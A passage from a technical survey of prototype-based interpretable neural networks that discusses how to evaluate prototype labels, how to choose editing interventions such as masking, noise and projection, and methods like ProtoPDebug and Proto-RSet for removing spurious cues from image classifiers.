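| Prototypes | 6.52 ± 1.93 | 7.88 ± 2.25 | 3.86 ± 1.94 |
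| Autoencoder features, highest variance | 5.91 ± 1.92 | 7.86 ± 1.84 | 4.33 ± 1.82 |
| Autoencoder features, most often active | 5.52 ± 1.81 | 7.47 ± 1.88 | 4.68 ± 1.82 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 ± 1.28 | 6.69 ± 1.84 | 5.02 ± 1.55 |
| Null model | 3.20 ± 1.02 | 4.03 ± 1.78 | 6.97 ± 1.28 |

If the disentanglement scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen prototype would score higher than a random set of sentences about 94% of the time, but higher than a feature from the better autoencoder group only about 59% of the time. Prototypes and the features from that group were also nearly equal in how many sequences contained the theme.

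The choice of comparisons may have favoured the prototypes too. Yordanov and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features for each layer and scored 32 features from each, selected by how often they were active. They describe this as cherry-picking in the autoencoder's favour, but a feature that is active very often probably responds to something general, so the selection could have lowered the scores. The conventional transformer has four attention heads per layer, compared with 32 prototypes, so each head has to perform more functions and would probably look more mixed whatever the architecture.

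GPT-5.1 applied themes loosely. Given ten random sentences, it found its main theme in four on average. It gave one second-layer prototype the theme "risks, problems or stressors" and counted that theme in nine of ten sequences. One of the ten is about a ring that may have inspired Tolkien and another is about deaf children's sign language and literacy, so it must have counted at least one of these as a risk or a problem. A sixth-layer prototype with the theme "educational or expository texts" had a disentanglement score of 4, a count of four and seven themes, close to the results for random sentences. In contrast, a prototype for dates and historical periods scored 9, with the theme in all ten sequences.

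A more basic limitation is that GPT-5.1 never had to use a label to predict which new sentences would activate the prototype. The scores therefore measure how uniform the top ten sequences are, and those are the sequences in which a prototype should look most consistent. Yordanov and colleagues themselves advise treating labels as "approximations rather than ground truth".

### Reading a prototype card

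Ley and colleagues collect the evidence about each PRISM prototype on a card. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, writes the label from the top of the vocabulary signature and summaries of the nearest training contexts. The card for prototype 8630 reads as follows.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | psychological concepts |
| Broad category | social and demographic |
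| Training context | "Arts' educational model also aims to build a sense of" |
| Another context | "which cultivates in each student a sense of" |
| Favoured tokens | purpose, belonging, ownership, identity, achievement |

Taken alone, the five favoured tokens look like psychological concepts, so the prototype may stand for those. It may have more to do with the phrase "a sense of", which ends both contexts and which all five tokens naturally complete. Both contexts are also about education, so the prototype may instead respond to the stated aims of schools. The card is not enough to tell which reading is right, because the contexts share both the phrase and the topic.

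Ley and colleagues describe the labels as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour, which is fair in this case. They published this card in a gallery of ten, for which they preferred prototypes whose signature and contexts visibly agreed, so the remaining 16,374 prototypes are likely to be harder to interpret on average.

### What counts as similar

All these readings assume that what a network treats as similar will look similar to a person. Doubts about this come mostly from image classifiers, where anyone can compare two pictures. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that carefully crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts could make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading. JPEG compression usually makes little visible difference to a photograph, so the network's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgement of whether two patches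 are alike. Projection did not prevent this problem in ProtoPNet, so high coverage in PRISM doesn't guarantee that a person looking at the nearest contexts will see why the model treats them as similar.

People often disagree with these networks about whether two patches show the same concept, even in ordinary photographs. This matters because failures caused by specially crafted noise may not tell us much about ordinary photographs. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, recruited online workers to judge six kinds of prototype classifier and a separate method for finding visual concepts. The pictures showed birds, cars, and cats and dogs with their wild relatives. The workers first judged whether a prototype's highlighted patch showed a relevant part of the subject. They accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes,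 and between 51.8% and 95.2% for the other methods. Then they saw a prototype next to the region it matched in a new image and judged whether the two showed the same concept. They said yes in only 43.0% of cases for the best method and 40.4% for ProtoPNet.

ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, had 89.6% of its prototypes accepted but only 35.0% of its matches. An editor who looked only at the prototypes would have thought them easy to understand, but would often have misjudged which images an edit would affect. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most for each classification, so weak, unimportant matches do not explain the low figures.

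In another test, participants saw a network's ten most active prototypes for an image and guessed which class the network had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96.0% of the time. But each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, so participants could have guessed correctly by adding up the confidences for each class, without understanding the pictures. The test also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. In ProtoPool, a variant whose classes share prototypes, ten were enough for 12% of decisions, and 100 of the 202 prototypes were enough for 39%. Its ten most active prototypes would therefore usually leave out much of the evidence behind a decision.

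### Where the network is looking

The highlighted region may be wrong. To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5%. This assumes that each cell depends on the part of the photograph directly beneath it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* points out that a cell can depend on a much larger area, known as its receptive field. In most of the networks that earlier studies used, the average receptive field covers the whole photograph, and the smallest average covers about 70% of it.

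A vector whose box surrounds a hummingbird's throat may therefore also depend on a feeder at the edge of the picture. The receptive field is an upper limit, because a pixel inside it can have almost no influence, but the editor cannot judge from the box how much influence the rest of the picture has. Misplaced heat maps may also explain some of the poor matches in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, who found the boxes misleading and instead outlined the strongest part of the heat map. If the heat map was in the wrong place, the participants were comparing regions that the network had not relied on.

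One way to repair this is to change the network. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* limits the receptive fields so that each cell can depend only on a part of the photograph, and calculates exactly which part. The other way is to keep the network and trace the similarity score back through its layers to the pixels. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) does this with prototypical relevance propagation. It also lists other responses to the criticism, such as showing several training examples for each prototype, as Ma and colleagues do, and scoring how consistent and stable the prototype's meaning is. More examples help separate the red throat from the grey head, but if they all come from the strongest matches, they still leave out the rest of the prototype's range.

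### Misleading examples in language classifiers

Text classifiers with prototypes have related problems. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers that explain a decision by showing the training text nearest to a prototype. Unlike ProtoPNet, these classifiers do not project their prototypes, so the text a user sees is not used to calculate the decision. In both systems where the researchers measured the distance, every prototype was some way from the text that represented it.

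The other fault is in how prototypes are chosen for display. Two of the systems ranked them by similarity to the input and ignored the output weights. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, while another has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2. The first ranks higher, but it adds only 0.45 to the logit, while the second adds 1.2. An editor who masked the first to reverse the decision would be removing the smaller contribution.

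Koulogeorge and colleagues propose ranking prototypes by similarity times weight, allowing only positive weights, and projecting each prototype onto its nearest training text. They describe the loss of accuracy as minor, and average accuracy rose slightly for two of the three systems. For the third, ProtoTex, it fell by 2.9 percentage points on average, and one version dropped from 77.6% to 63.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Projection gives the editor a real text to read, but it does not show which feature of the text matters, and it can move a prototype far enough to change what the classifier does.

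### Turning a reading into a prediction

A reading of a prototype is only useful for editing if an edit could prove it wrong. Before making the edit, the editor should write down which outputs will change, on which inputs and by roughly how much, and which similar inputs will be unaffected. For at least one of these inputs, a rival reading should lead to a different prediction. The inputs should be new, because the top ten inputs were already used to choose the label.

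The prediction also has to go beyond what the network's equations guarantee. Masking an active PRISM prototype while keeping the old residual changes the logits by an amount that can be calculated in advance. If the logit of "purpose" falls after prototype 8630 is masked, that confirms the calculation but isn't evidence that the label is right.

The two main readings of that prototype imply that masking it will affect different prompts. One set of prompts could end in "a sense of" but have nothing to do with psychology or schools, such as a story about retired engineers who join a rowing club. Another set could come from psychology textbooks, where "purpose" or "identity" is a likely next word but the phrase is absent. In both sets, "purpose" and "identity" should start with a probability between about 10% and 50%, so that a change is visible. If the prototype completes the phrase, masking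 it might lower their probability by at least a fifth in the rowing prompts and by less than a fiftieth in the psychology ones. If it represents psychological concepts, the psychology prompts should change at least as much as the rowing ones. If they do change that much, the "sense of" reading is wrong, even if it fits the contexts on the card.

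## Choosing what to put in a prototype's place

Masking prototype 8630 is enough to test its label, because both readings let us predict what happens when its contribution is removed. But overwriting a prototype requires choosing new values for it, and that choice determines what the edit tests.

### Removing a meaning and writing one in

Removing a prototype tests whether the model needs it for some behaviour. Replacing it with a vector that has a different meaning tests whether that vector is enough to produce a behaviour while the rest of the model stays the same. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose two of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the ruby-throated hummingbird both represent the red throat. Masking either one may change no predictions, because the other still supplies evidence for the species, and the editor might conclude that the network ignores throats. Copying one of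 these vectors into another species' prototype will give red-throated birds more evidence for that species, which shows that the vector responds to them.

A prototype can also be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient. Yordanov and colleagues found one that responded to text about New Zealand. In a sentence about the explorer Abel Tasman, replacing the prototype with random numbers lowered the probability of "zealand" by 20.7% of its original value, and masking its write gate lowered it by 21.5%. The prediction depended on this prototype, but also on the tokens, which supply the channel's content, and on later layers, which turn that content into a prediction. The same vector might therefore have no effect in a model that had never learned the name.

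### Zero and average values

Masking is usually the best way to remove a prototype, since it leaves the vector unchanged and is easy to undo. Replacing the vector with zeros is a poor substitute in the Prototype Transformer, because the softmax still gives a zero vector a share of every token. That share can even grow for tokens that the old prototype scored below zero. In PRISM, the cosine similarity of a zero vector is zero divided by zero, which most programs would return as zero. The prototype would then never be active, so the edit would have the same effect as masking, except that another prototype could take its place in the top k.

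A drawback of masking is that it removes the constant part of a prototype's contribution along with the part that varies between inputs. Suppose a ProtoPNet prototype scores 6 on a tenth of photographs and 1 on the rest, with an output weight of 1. Masking it lowers its species' score by 6 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, although the photographs in the second group contain nothing like the prototype. An editor who wants to know only whether the network uses the difference between the groups can instead fix the prototype's score at its average, 1.5. This lowers the species' score by 4.5 points in the first group and raises it by half a point in the second.

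No photograph in this example scores 1.5, so using the average puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. The alternative is resampling, which replaces the score with one from another photograph chosen at random and repeats this many times.

The case for using values the model really produces comes mainly from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They altered a word in a sentence, either by adding random noise to its representation or by swapping it for a similar word. They then restored one component's activations from the unaltered run and measured how much of the original answer came back. For sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".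 When the second "John" became "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the model's full preference for the right name after the swap, but only about half of it after the noise.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information, though they call this evidence tentative. They worry that the same could happen with any intervention that puts a model in unfamiliar states, including ablation (removing a component to see what changes). But they did not compare zero, average and resampled values, and they added noise to the input rather than to stored parameters. Their results are a reason to try resampling, but they don't show that it gives better answers for prototypes.

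An editor can also average the prototype vectors themselves and replace one of them with the result. This tests whether it matters how that prototype differs from the others. However, an average of vectors pointing in different directions is short. If 32 vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only 0.18, and in the Prototype Transformer its scores would be close to those of a zero vector. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2022), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, prove that a weighted average of four equally long vectors may not keep their length. They instead average the squares of the entries and take the square root. This never gives a negative entry, but hidden states in a language model have both positive and negative entries, so it would be better there to take the ordinary average and rescale it.

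### Random noise

In two of the three networks, filling a prototype with random numbers has almost the same effect as masking it. The largest PRISM model has hidden states of 1,600 numbers. A random vector of that size typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.025 with any of them, positive or negative, so it would rarely be among the 32 most similar of 16,384 prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a vector of 128 random numbers between 0 and 1 typically has a squared distance of at least 10 from every patch, which gives a score of about 0.1 or less.

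In the Prototype Transformer, a random vector still writes to its channel and reads from it, so replacing a prototype with noise tests something different from removing it. How selective the channel remains depends on the random vector's length. Each layer first normalises the hidden state, which in the larger model gives it a length of about 22.6 (the square root of 512), ignoring a learned scaling factor. Its dot product with a random vector may be positive or negative, and typically has a magnitude of about the random vector's length.

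Suppose the other 31 prototypes all score 0 for a token and the temperature is 1. Random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common scale for starting training, give a vector of length 0.45. This vector would typically score between −0.45 and 0.45 and get between 2.0% and 4.8% of the token. A random vector of length 2 would typically get between 0.4% and 19%. The channel would therefore be unselective with the short vector and would select arbitrary tokens with the long one.

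Yordanov and colleagues used noise at the scale they had started training with. If training made the prototypes longer, the edit changed both the vector's direction and its length. Rescaling the noise to the length of the old prototype would test the direction alone.

With noise that long, an important word in the test sentence may get 0.4% or 19% depending on the draw, so we learn little from a single random vector. If the effect on a sentence varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, we cannot distinguish an effect of −10 points from no effect using one draw. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard error to 2 points, which is enough. The editor should report the spread as well as the average, and use the same number of draws for the control edit. Yordanov and colleagues give one figure per sentence and do not say how many draws it is based on.

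Their results show that the choice between noise and masking can matter a lot. In one of three models trained from different random starting points, they edited a prototype for COVID and measured the probability of "COVID" in 16 sentences. Noise and the write-gate mask moved this probability in opposite directions in nine of the sentences. In a sentence about rehabilitation programmes, noise raised it by 3.9% and the mask lowered it by 22.0%. An unlucky draw of noise probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because noise and the read-gate mask moved the probability in the same direction in 14 of the 16 sentences, and the two masks ought to be equivalent.

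The New Zealand prototype gave much more consistent results. In a sentence about the Treaty of Waitangi, the probability of "zealand" fell by 12.4% with noise, 12.5% with the write mask and 12.9% with the read mask. I trust that effect more than one that appears with only one kind of edit.

Yordanov and colleagues consider masking more rigorous because it involves no randomness, which is a good reason to prefer it. They also point out that, on one sentence, masking produced a larger gap than noise did between the effect of editing their "female" prototype and that of editing another for "male", about 33.6 percentage points compared with 29.3. This is a weaker argument, since we don't know how large the true gap is.

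### Small shifts, rescaling and swaps

Shifting a prototype slightly measures how sensitive the output is to its current value. In a softmax, raising a prototype's score by a small amount changes its share s by about s(1 − s) times that amount. Raising the score by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a share of 50%, but only 0.3 points to a share of 3% and 0.1 points to a share of 99%. A prototype that dominates a token can therefore seem unimportant in this test, even though masking it would remove almost everything the token puts into the layer's channels.

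Rescaling a prototype is different from scaling its contribution. Suppose a Prototype Transformer layer has three prototypes, and the second and third score 1 and 0 on each of two tokens. If the first scores 2 on one token and −1 on the other, doubling its length raises its share from 67% to 94% on the first token and lowers it from 9% to 4% on the second. This makes the prototype more selective, whereas boosting its contribution would strengthen it on both tokens. Rescaling has no such interpretation in ProtoPNet, where doubling an entry of 0.8, for example, moves it above 1, the limit for entries in patch vectors.

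Another prototype's vector is a more realistic replacement than noise, and swapping two prototypes' vectors is especially informative because it leaves the set of vectors unchanged. In PRISM, a swap has no effect, since nothing else in the model belongs to a particular prototype. In the Prototype Transformer's equations, the only other number specific to each prototype is its decay rate, so a swap within a layer tests whether the decay rates suit the vectors. For example, an editor could swap the vector of the prototype for phrases such as "in the" with that of the slower-decaying prototype for expressions of change. If perplexity barely changed, we could infer little about what the two prototypes do from their decay rates. In ProtoPNet, a swap between species tests the output weights, because each vector then supplies evidence for the other's species.

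### Projection

Projection is the only kind of overwriting that researchers do routinely. In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues first train the image features and prototypes with the output weights fixed, then project the prototypes, and then adjust the output weights. They may repeat this cycle.

Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, use a similar step in ProtoryNet, which classifies reviews. ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a review to its nearest prototype and passes the sequence of matches to a recurrent network. Every ten rounds of training, they replace each prototype with the representation of the nearest training sentence. They don't restrict the choice by class, because only whole reviews have labels. The similarity between a sentence and a prototype at distance d is e^(−d/10), which falls only from 0.90 at a distance of 1 to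 0.82 at a distance of 2. Moving a prototype slightly will therefore have little effect unless some sentences become closer to a different prototype. Training continues after most of the replacements, so the recurrent network can adapt to them.

Chen and colleagues' proof that projection leaves predictions unchanged assumes a correct classification with a large lead. It also assumes that each prototype's best-matching patch stays the same after projection, and that the prototype moves no more than a certain fraction of its distance from that patch. If δ is 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22% of that distance, and the squared distance may not exceed 0.5. The limit for prototypes of other species is slightly stricter.

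These limits are tightest for the images that a prototype matches best. If ε is 0.0001, the head prototype that scores 6.499 on the red-bellied woodpecker is about 0.04 away from the matching patch, so it may move by only about 0.008. The theorem doesn't cover the training image that supplies the new vector, because the prototype moves the whole distance to that image's patch. That move is harmless for that prototype, since its score rises to the maximum. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a prediction to stay the same, but far from necessary.

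The theorem also assumes output weights of 1 towards a prototype's own species and 0 towards the others. At the first projection, the weights towards other species are still −0.5, so the proof doesn't apply until a later cycle, and then only approximately. An editor should therefore measure accuracy immediately before and after projection. The loss that Koulogeorge and colleagues found in ProtoTex shows that projection can do real damage in other networks.

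Ley and colleagues treat PRISM's prototypes as cluster centres, so they leave projection for future work. Projecting the prototypes after training would leave every prediction unchanged, because the recomputed residual cancels any overwrite. But it would change the vocabulary signatures, and therefore the effect of any later suppression or boosting. In their larger training runs, average coverage was between about 0.94 and 1.00. At 0.94, projecting a prototype while keeping its length would move it by about 35% of that length, which could alter its signature noticeably.

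### Writing in a chosen example

Projection replaces a prototype with the nearest example, so it changes the prototype's meaning as little as possible. To give a prototype a new meaning, the editor chooses the example. This is simplest in ProtoPNet, where the editor can substitute the vector of a white-throat patch and know in advance which species it will support, because the prototype's output weights stay the same. But the vector may also encode the patch's lighting or background, so it is safer to repeat the edit with white throats from several photographs.

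Replacing a prototype's vector may not be enough to make the network use its new meaning correctly. In a version of ProtoryNet trained on Amazon reviews, Hong and colleagues found that 92 of 200 prototypes were never the nearest match for any validation sentence. An editor could probably replace one of these without losing an existing meaning. If the new vector represented a complaint about late delivery, similar complaints would probably start to match it. But the recurrent network may have had little training on how to respond to that prototype, so a match could push the prediction towards a positive review.

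In PRISM, adding a behaviour is easy, but we would not learn much from success. If the editor uses the hidden state from a position where the model is about to predict "purpose" as the new prototype, its vocabulary signature is the same as the model's logits at that position. It follows from the equations that, with the old residual held fixed, the prototype will favour "purpose" wherever it is active. The experiment would still be useful for finding out where the prototype becomes active and what else it changes.

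A more demanding test would be to align the prototypes of a trained Prototype Transformer with concepts people care about, which Yordanov and colleagues name as future work. Their edits erase meanings, and the PRISM interventions scale contributions the model already makes, so neither shows that someone can give a prototype a chosen meaning. The adjustments to ProSeNet, which were meant only to clarify its explanations, do not show this either.

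To try this with chess, an editor could average the hidden states of chess words at one layer, subtract the average hidden state of ordinary text, and rescale the result to the length of the old prototype. Without rescaling, even a token with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the chess prototype could score about 51 and go almost entirely into the chess channel, because a normalised hidden state has a dot product of 512 with itself.

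The new vector should make the write gate respond to chess words, but the read gate may not follow, because it has its own matrix in every layer except the first. The chess channel could therefore fill with the right content while the wrong tokens read from it. The editor should check both gates on new passages before looking at the predictions. It would be evidence of success if the chess vector raised the probability of later chess words more than a cookery vector of equal length did under the same procedure. If the gates respond correctly but the predictions don't change, the vector is not enough to produce the behaviour in that model.

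### Matching the edit to the question

The control in each row should use the same operation as the main edit. If the edit writes in a new vector, the control should write in one of the same length.

| Question | Edit | Control or check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this prototype? | Mask it | Mask an unrelated prototype |
| Does the model use the way its activation varies between inputs? | Fix the activation at its average, or resample it | Do the same to an unrelated prototype |
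| Does the vector's direction matter while its channel stays open? | Write in random vectors of the old length, over many draws | Use as many draws on an unrelated prototype |
| How sensitive is the output to the current vector? | Shift it slightly in several directions | Shift an unrelated prototype by the same amounts |
| Do the decay rate or output weights suit this vector? | Swap it with another prototype | Swap two unrelated prototypes |
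| Can a real example stand in for the prototype? | Project it | Measure accuracy before and after, without retraining |
| Is a vector enough to produce a behaviour? | Write in the representation of chosen examples | Write in examples of an unrelated concept |

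## Correcting image classifiers by removing or replacing prototypes

Suppose one of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the ruby-throated hummingbird matches the red plastic of garden feeders. It may raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, because feeders and hummingbirds often appear together. But it also adds evidence for a hummingbird when the bird at the feeder is a sparrow, and it gives little help in recognizing a hummingbird at a flower. Researchers have tried several ways to remove such a cue, from changing a few output weights to retraining the whole network.

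Unwanted prototypes like this are common. Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species and counted the prototypes whose source patch did not overlap the bird. They found between 157 and 251 out of 2,000 in each run, some with large output weights. They located the patches by enlarging the grid of similarity scores, so some of these prototypes may still depend on the bird.

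### Setting the output weights to zero

The quickest correction is to mask the feeder prototype by setting all its output weights to zero. When Gerstenberger and colleagues masked every prototype that did not overlap the bird, average accuracy over ten runs fell only from 77.8% to 77.0%.

Medical researchers have used the same edit on PIP-Net, a related classifier that treats each channel of its image features as a prototype. PIP-Net has output weights but no separate prototype vectors to overwrite. In 2023, *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* tested it on fractures and skin cancer and reported that people could correct its reasoning by disabling unwanted prototypes. *PIPNet3D* (2024) applied a version to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and suppressed the prototypes that showed no coherent pattern. Performance did not change significantly,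 which suggests that the classifier did not need those prototypes but does not show that its decisions improved.

Setting a prototype's weights to zero works badly if the prototype mixes an unwanted cue with a useful one. If the hummingbird prototype responds to both red feeders and red throats, this edit also removes the evidence from throats. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which develops an interactive method for PIP-Net, notes that users often come across prototypes without a clear concept.

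### Refitting the last layer

After a prototype is removed, the remaining output weights may no longer be the best ones, because they were trained with that prototype present. Refitting the last layer adjusts these weights without changing the image features or prototype vectors. When Gerstenberger and colleagues refitted it, accuracy recovered to 77.6%, which was not significantly different from the original 77.8%.

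The refit has to hold the removed prototype's weights at exactly zero. Donnelly and colleagues also tried only penalizing any weight on removed prototypes. With the penalty, these prototypes regained some influence, and their total weight grew as more were removed.

Retraining more than the last layer can lower accuracy. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) started with 2,000 bird prototypes and repeatedly merged the most similar ones, adding each deleted prototype's output weights to its partner's. With 400 prototypes left in one network, accuracy was 74.7% when they refitted only the last layer after each step, but at most 65.9% when they also retrained the prototypes or the whole network. They retrained for only 25 iterations per step, so longer training might narrow the gap. Even merging prototypes at random worked surprisingly well until half of them were gone,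 so an editor who removes the wrong prototypes may see little change in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues had already proposed pruning background prototypes from ProtoPNet automatically. Their method deletes prototypes that are not clearly associated with one class, since a patch of sky or foliage could match photographs of many species. Schlinge and colleagues measured accuracy before and after pruning on four datasets, averaging four runs for each. On the last dataset, the network predicted an animal's attributes instead of its species.

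| Dataset | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2% ± 1.3 | 69.1% ± 1.8 |
| Cars | 82.6% ± 1.1 | 81.8% ± 0.6 |
| Animals in varied surroundings | 90.0% ± 1.3 | 90.2% ± 1.2 |
| Animal attributes | 43.9% ± 3.0 | 40.6% ± 8.5 |

Accuracy fell on three of the four, but every difference is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations, so this is only weak evidence that pruning lowers accuracy. More worryingly, the regions highlighted by the remaining prototypes on the bird photographs overlapped the background about as much as before pruning. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that pruning did not effectively remove the background prototypes.

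The pruning rule would probably miss our feeder prototype as well. If feeders appear almost only with hummingbirds, the prototype is clearly associated with one species, so the rule keeps it. The rule finds backgrounds that many species share, but the most misleading cues tend to occur with a single class. A person therefore has to look at the prototypes and choose which ones to remove.

Even with the right choice, refitting may increase the weight of another prototype that responds partly to feeders, because feeders still appear in the training photographs and help to predict the species.

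### Retraining with penalties

ProtoPDebug retrains the network to avoid the cue. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed it to work in rounds. In each round, a person looks at the training images that activate each prototype most. If a match is on a feeder, the program cuts out the region that contains 95% of the activation and stores its representation as a forbidden patch, either for one species or for all of them. If a match is on a useful feature, the person can store it as a patch to remember. The program then retrains the network with two extra terms in the training objective:

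forgetting loss = (1/v) Σ max act(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/v) Σ min act(p, r)

Both sums run over the v classes, and act is the usual similarity score between a prototype and a patch. For each class, the forgetting loss takes the highest score between any of its prototypes p and any of its forbidden patches f. Training lowers this score by pushing the prototype away from the patch. Because the maximum covers all the class's prototypes, the loss also rises if another prototype moves towards the feeder.

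The remembering loss takes the lowest similarity score between any prototype of the class and any patch r that the person wants to keep, and training raises that score. As written, the loss pushes every prototype of the class to resemble every remembered patch, so giving it a large weight could make the prototypes more alike.

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on photographs of five bird species. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of three of the species, using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs unaltered. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant, did worse even with marked pixels for every training photograph. But ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to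 use water, which the researchers had not told it to avoid.

A harder test used real backgrounds and the five species for which those backgrounds misled ProtoPNet most. Average F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. More than half of the total gain came from one species, whose F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The average share of a prototype's activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 88%. After the person rejected a prototype for tree branches, the model learned a new one for a chain for the same species. The person accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections.

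Bontempelli and colleagues also tried to correct a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on these images relied on traces of the equipment and on annotations. Over several rounds, F1 on X-rays from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54, but the corrected classifier may still have been poor. The test set contained 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so if F1 refers to the positive class, answering "positive" every time would score 0.51.

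### Pushing prototypes away from rejected patches

Gerstenberger and colleagues also tried replacing unwanted prototypes instead of masking them. They first project every prototype onto its nearest training patch. A user rejects the prototypes whose patches do not show a bird, and the program stores the rejected vectors as "antitypes". Training then adds a penalty for any prototype close to an antitype. The penalty is ProtoPNet's similarity score between the two, divided by its highest possible value, so it is 1 when they coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. Only the largest penalty counts at each step. In this version the network that produces the image features can stay fixed, so the method mainly changes the prototype vectors.

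The penalty does not specify where a prototype should go instead. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes still had patches that did not overlap a bird, and all of them had moved from one piece of background to another. After five rounds, no such prototypes remained, and the number of prototypes that overlapped the bird by at least 75% had risen from 1,077 to 1,583.

Accuracy after refitting the last layer was 74.9%, compared with 77.6% for masking and refitting. This difference doesn't show that masking is the better correction, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, and some backgrounds probably help to identify species there too. A network that uses less background would lose this advantage. Test photographs in which backgrounds are unrelated to species would be needed to tell whether the lower accuracy is a real drawback.

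Gerstenberger and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about 350 clicks, far less work than outlining the bird in some 6,200 training photographs. But the user clicks only to reject a prototype, and checking all 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds takes 10,000 judgements. The researchers used existing outlines of the birds to simulate the user, so the results assume a user who never gets tired or makes mistakes.

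### Choosing among models computed in advance

Retraining after every correction is slow, and the user may dislike the result. Proto-RSet (Donnelly et al., 2025) instead calculates a large set of nearly equally good models in advance, known as a Rashomon set, and lets the user choose among them.

To make the calculation feasible, Proto-RSet fixes the image features and the prototype vectors and varies only the output weights. It also allows each prototype to support only its own class. For 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, this reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000. With the rest of the network fixed, the training loss has the shape of a bowl, with one lowest point at the best weights, w*. Near that point, a quadratic approximates it well:

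loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the bowl curves in every direction. It has one row and one column per weight, so restricting the weights reduces it from 160 billion numbers to 4 million. There is no linear term because the slope at the lowest point is zero.

The user accepts any model whose loss stays below a limit. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set this limit 10% above the lowest loss. The acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. To remove a prototype, the user requires its weight to be zero, which restricts the weights to a flat slice through the ellipsoid. This slice is another ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so the user can remove more prototypes the same way. If the slice is empty, every acceptable model uses the prototype, and the program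 reports this.

For example, suppose a species has two prototypes, each with a best weight of 1, and the lowest loss is 2, so the loss may rise by at most 0.2. Let H have 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, which means that the two prototypes tend to score highly on the same photographs. If we set one weight to zero and leave the other at 1, the loss rises by 0.5, which is over the limit. If we also raise the other weight to 1.8, the loss rises by only 0.18. Proto-RSet could therefore remove the prototype, but only by giving the remaining one a much larger weight.

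This also happens in real classifiers. In the earlier case, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight on prototype 415. In a photograph of a least auklet, removing a different prototype raised the weight on another from 5.0 to 9.0. If prototype 414 had matched feeders and 415 had matched wings, the classifier would have shifted to different evidence, as the editor wanted. If 415 had also responded partly to feeders, the correction would have strengthened the rest of the unwanted cue.

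Proto-RSet never changes a prototype vector. If no acceptable model satisfies the user, it can add prototypes by choosing training photographs at random and copying the vector of one random patch from each. It then recalculates the ellipsoid with the larger set and reapplies the user's earlier choices. A random patch may show another feeder, so someone has to inspect the new prototypes too.

### Accuracy and speed

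Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, using six networks to produce the image features. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, they started with a trained classifier and used Proto-RSet to remove up to 100 prototypes at random. Test accuracy stayed at or slightly above its original level in every combination. Calculating each set of models took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took at most a few seconds.

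They compared Proto-RSet with four other procedures. Setting the output weights to zero was almost instantaneous but reduced accuracy. ProtoPDebug also reduced accuracy, and it was so slow that they tried it at only a few points. Refitting with a penalty and refitting after a strict removal both took orders of magnitude longer per removal than Proto-RSet. The paper is unclear about which of these two kept its accuracy. The main text names strict removal, but the caption of the accuracy graph names refitting with a penalty.

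Removing prototypes at random tests whether a classifier can lose prototypes without losing accuracy. It is a poor test of correction, because an unwanted prototype is one that fits the training data for a bad reason. To test correction, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and asked people to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares.

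Of the 51 people who finished the task, the researchers excluded 20 who found too few of these prototypes or removed more than two that came from unaltered photographs. The other 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average. The researchers then applied four procedures to each participant's choices.

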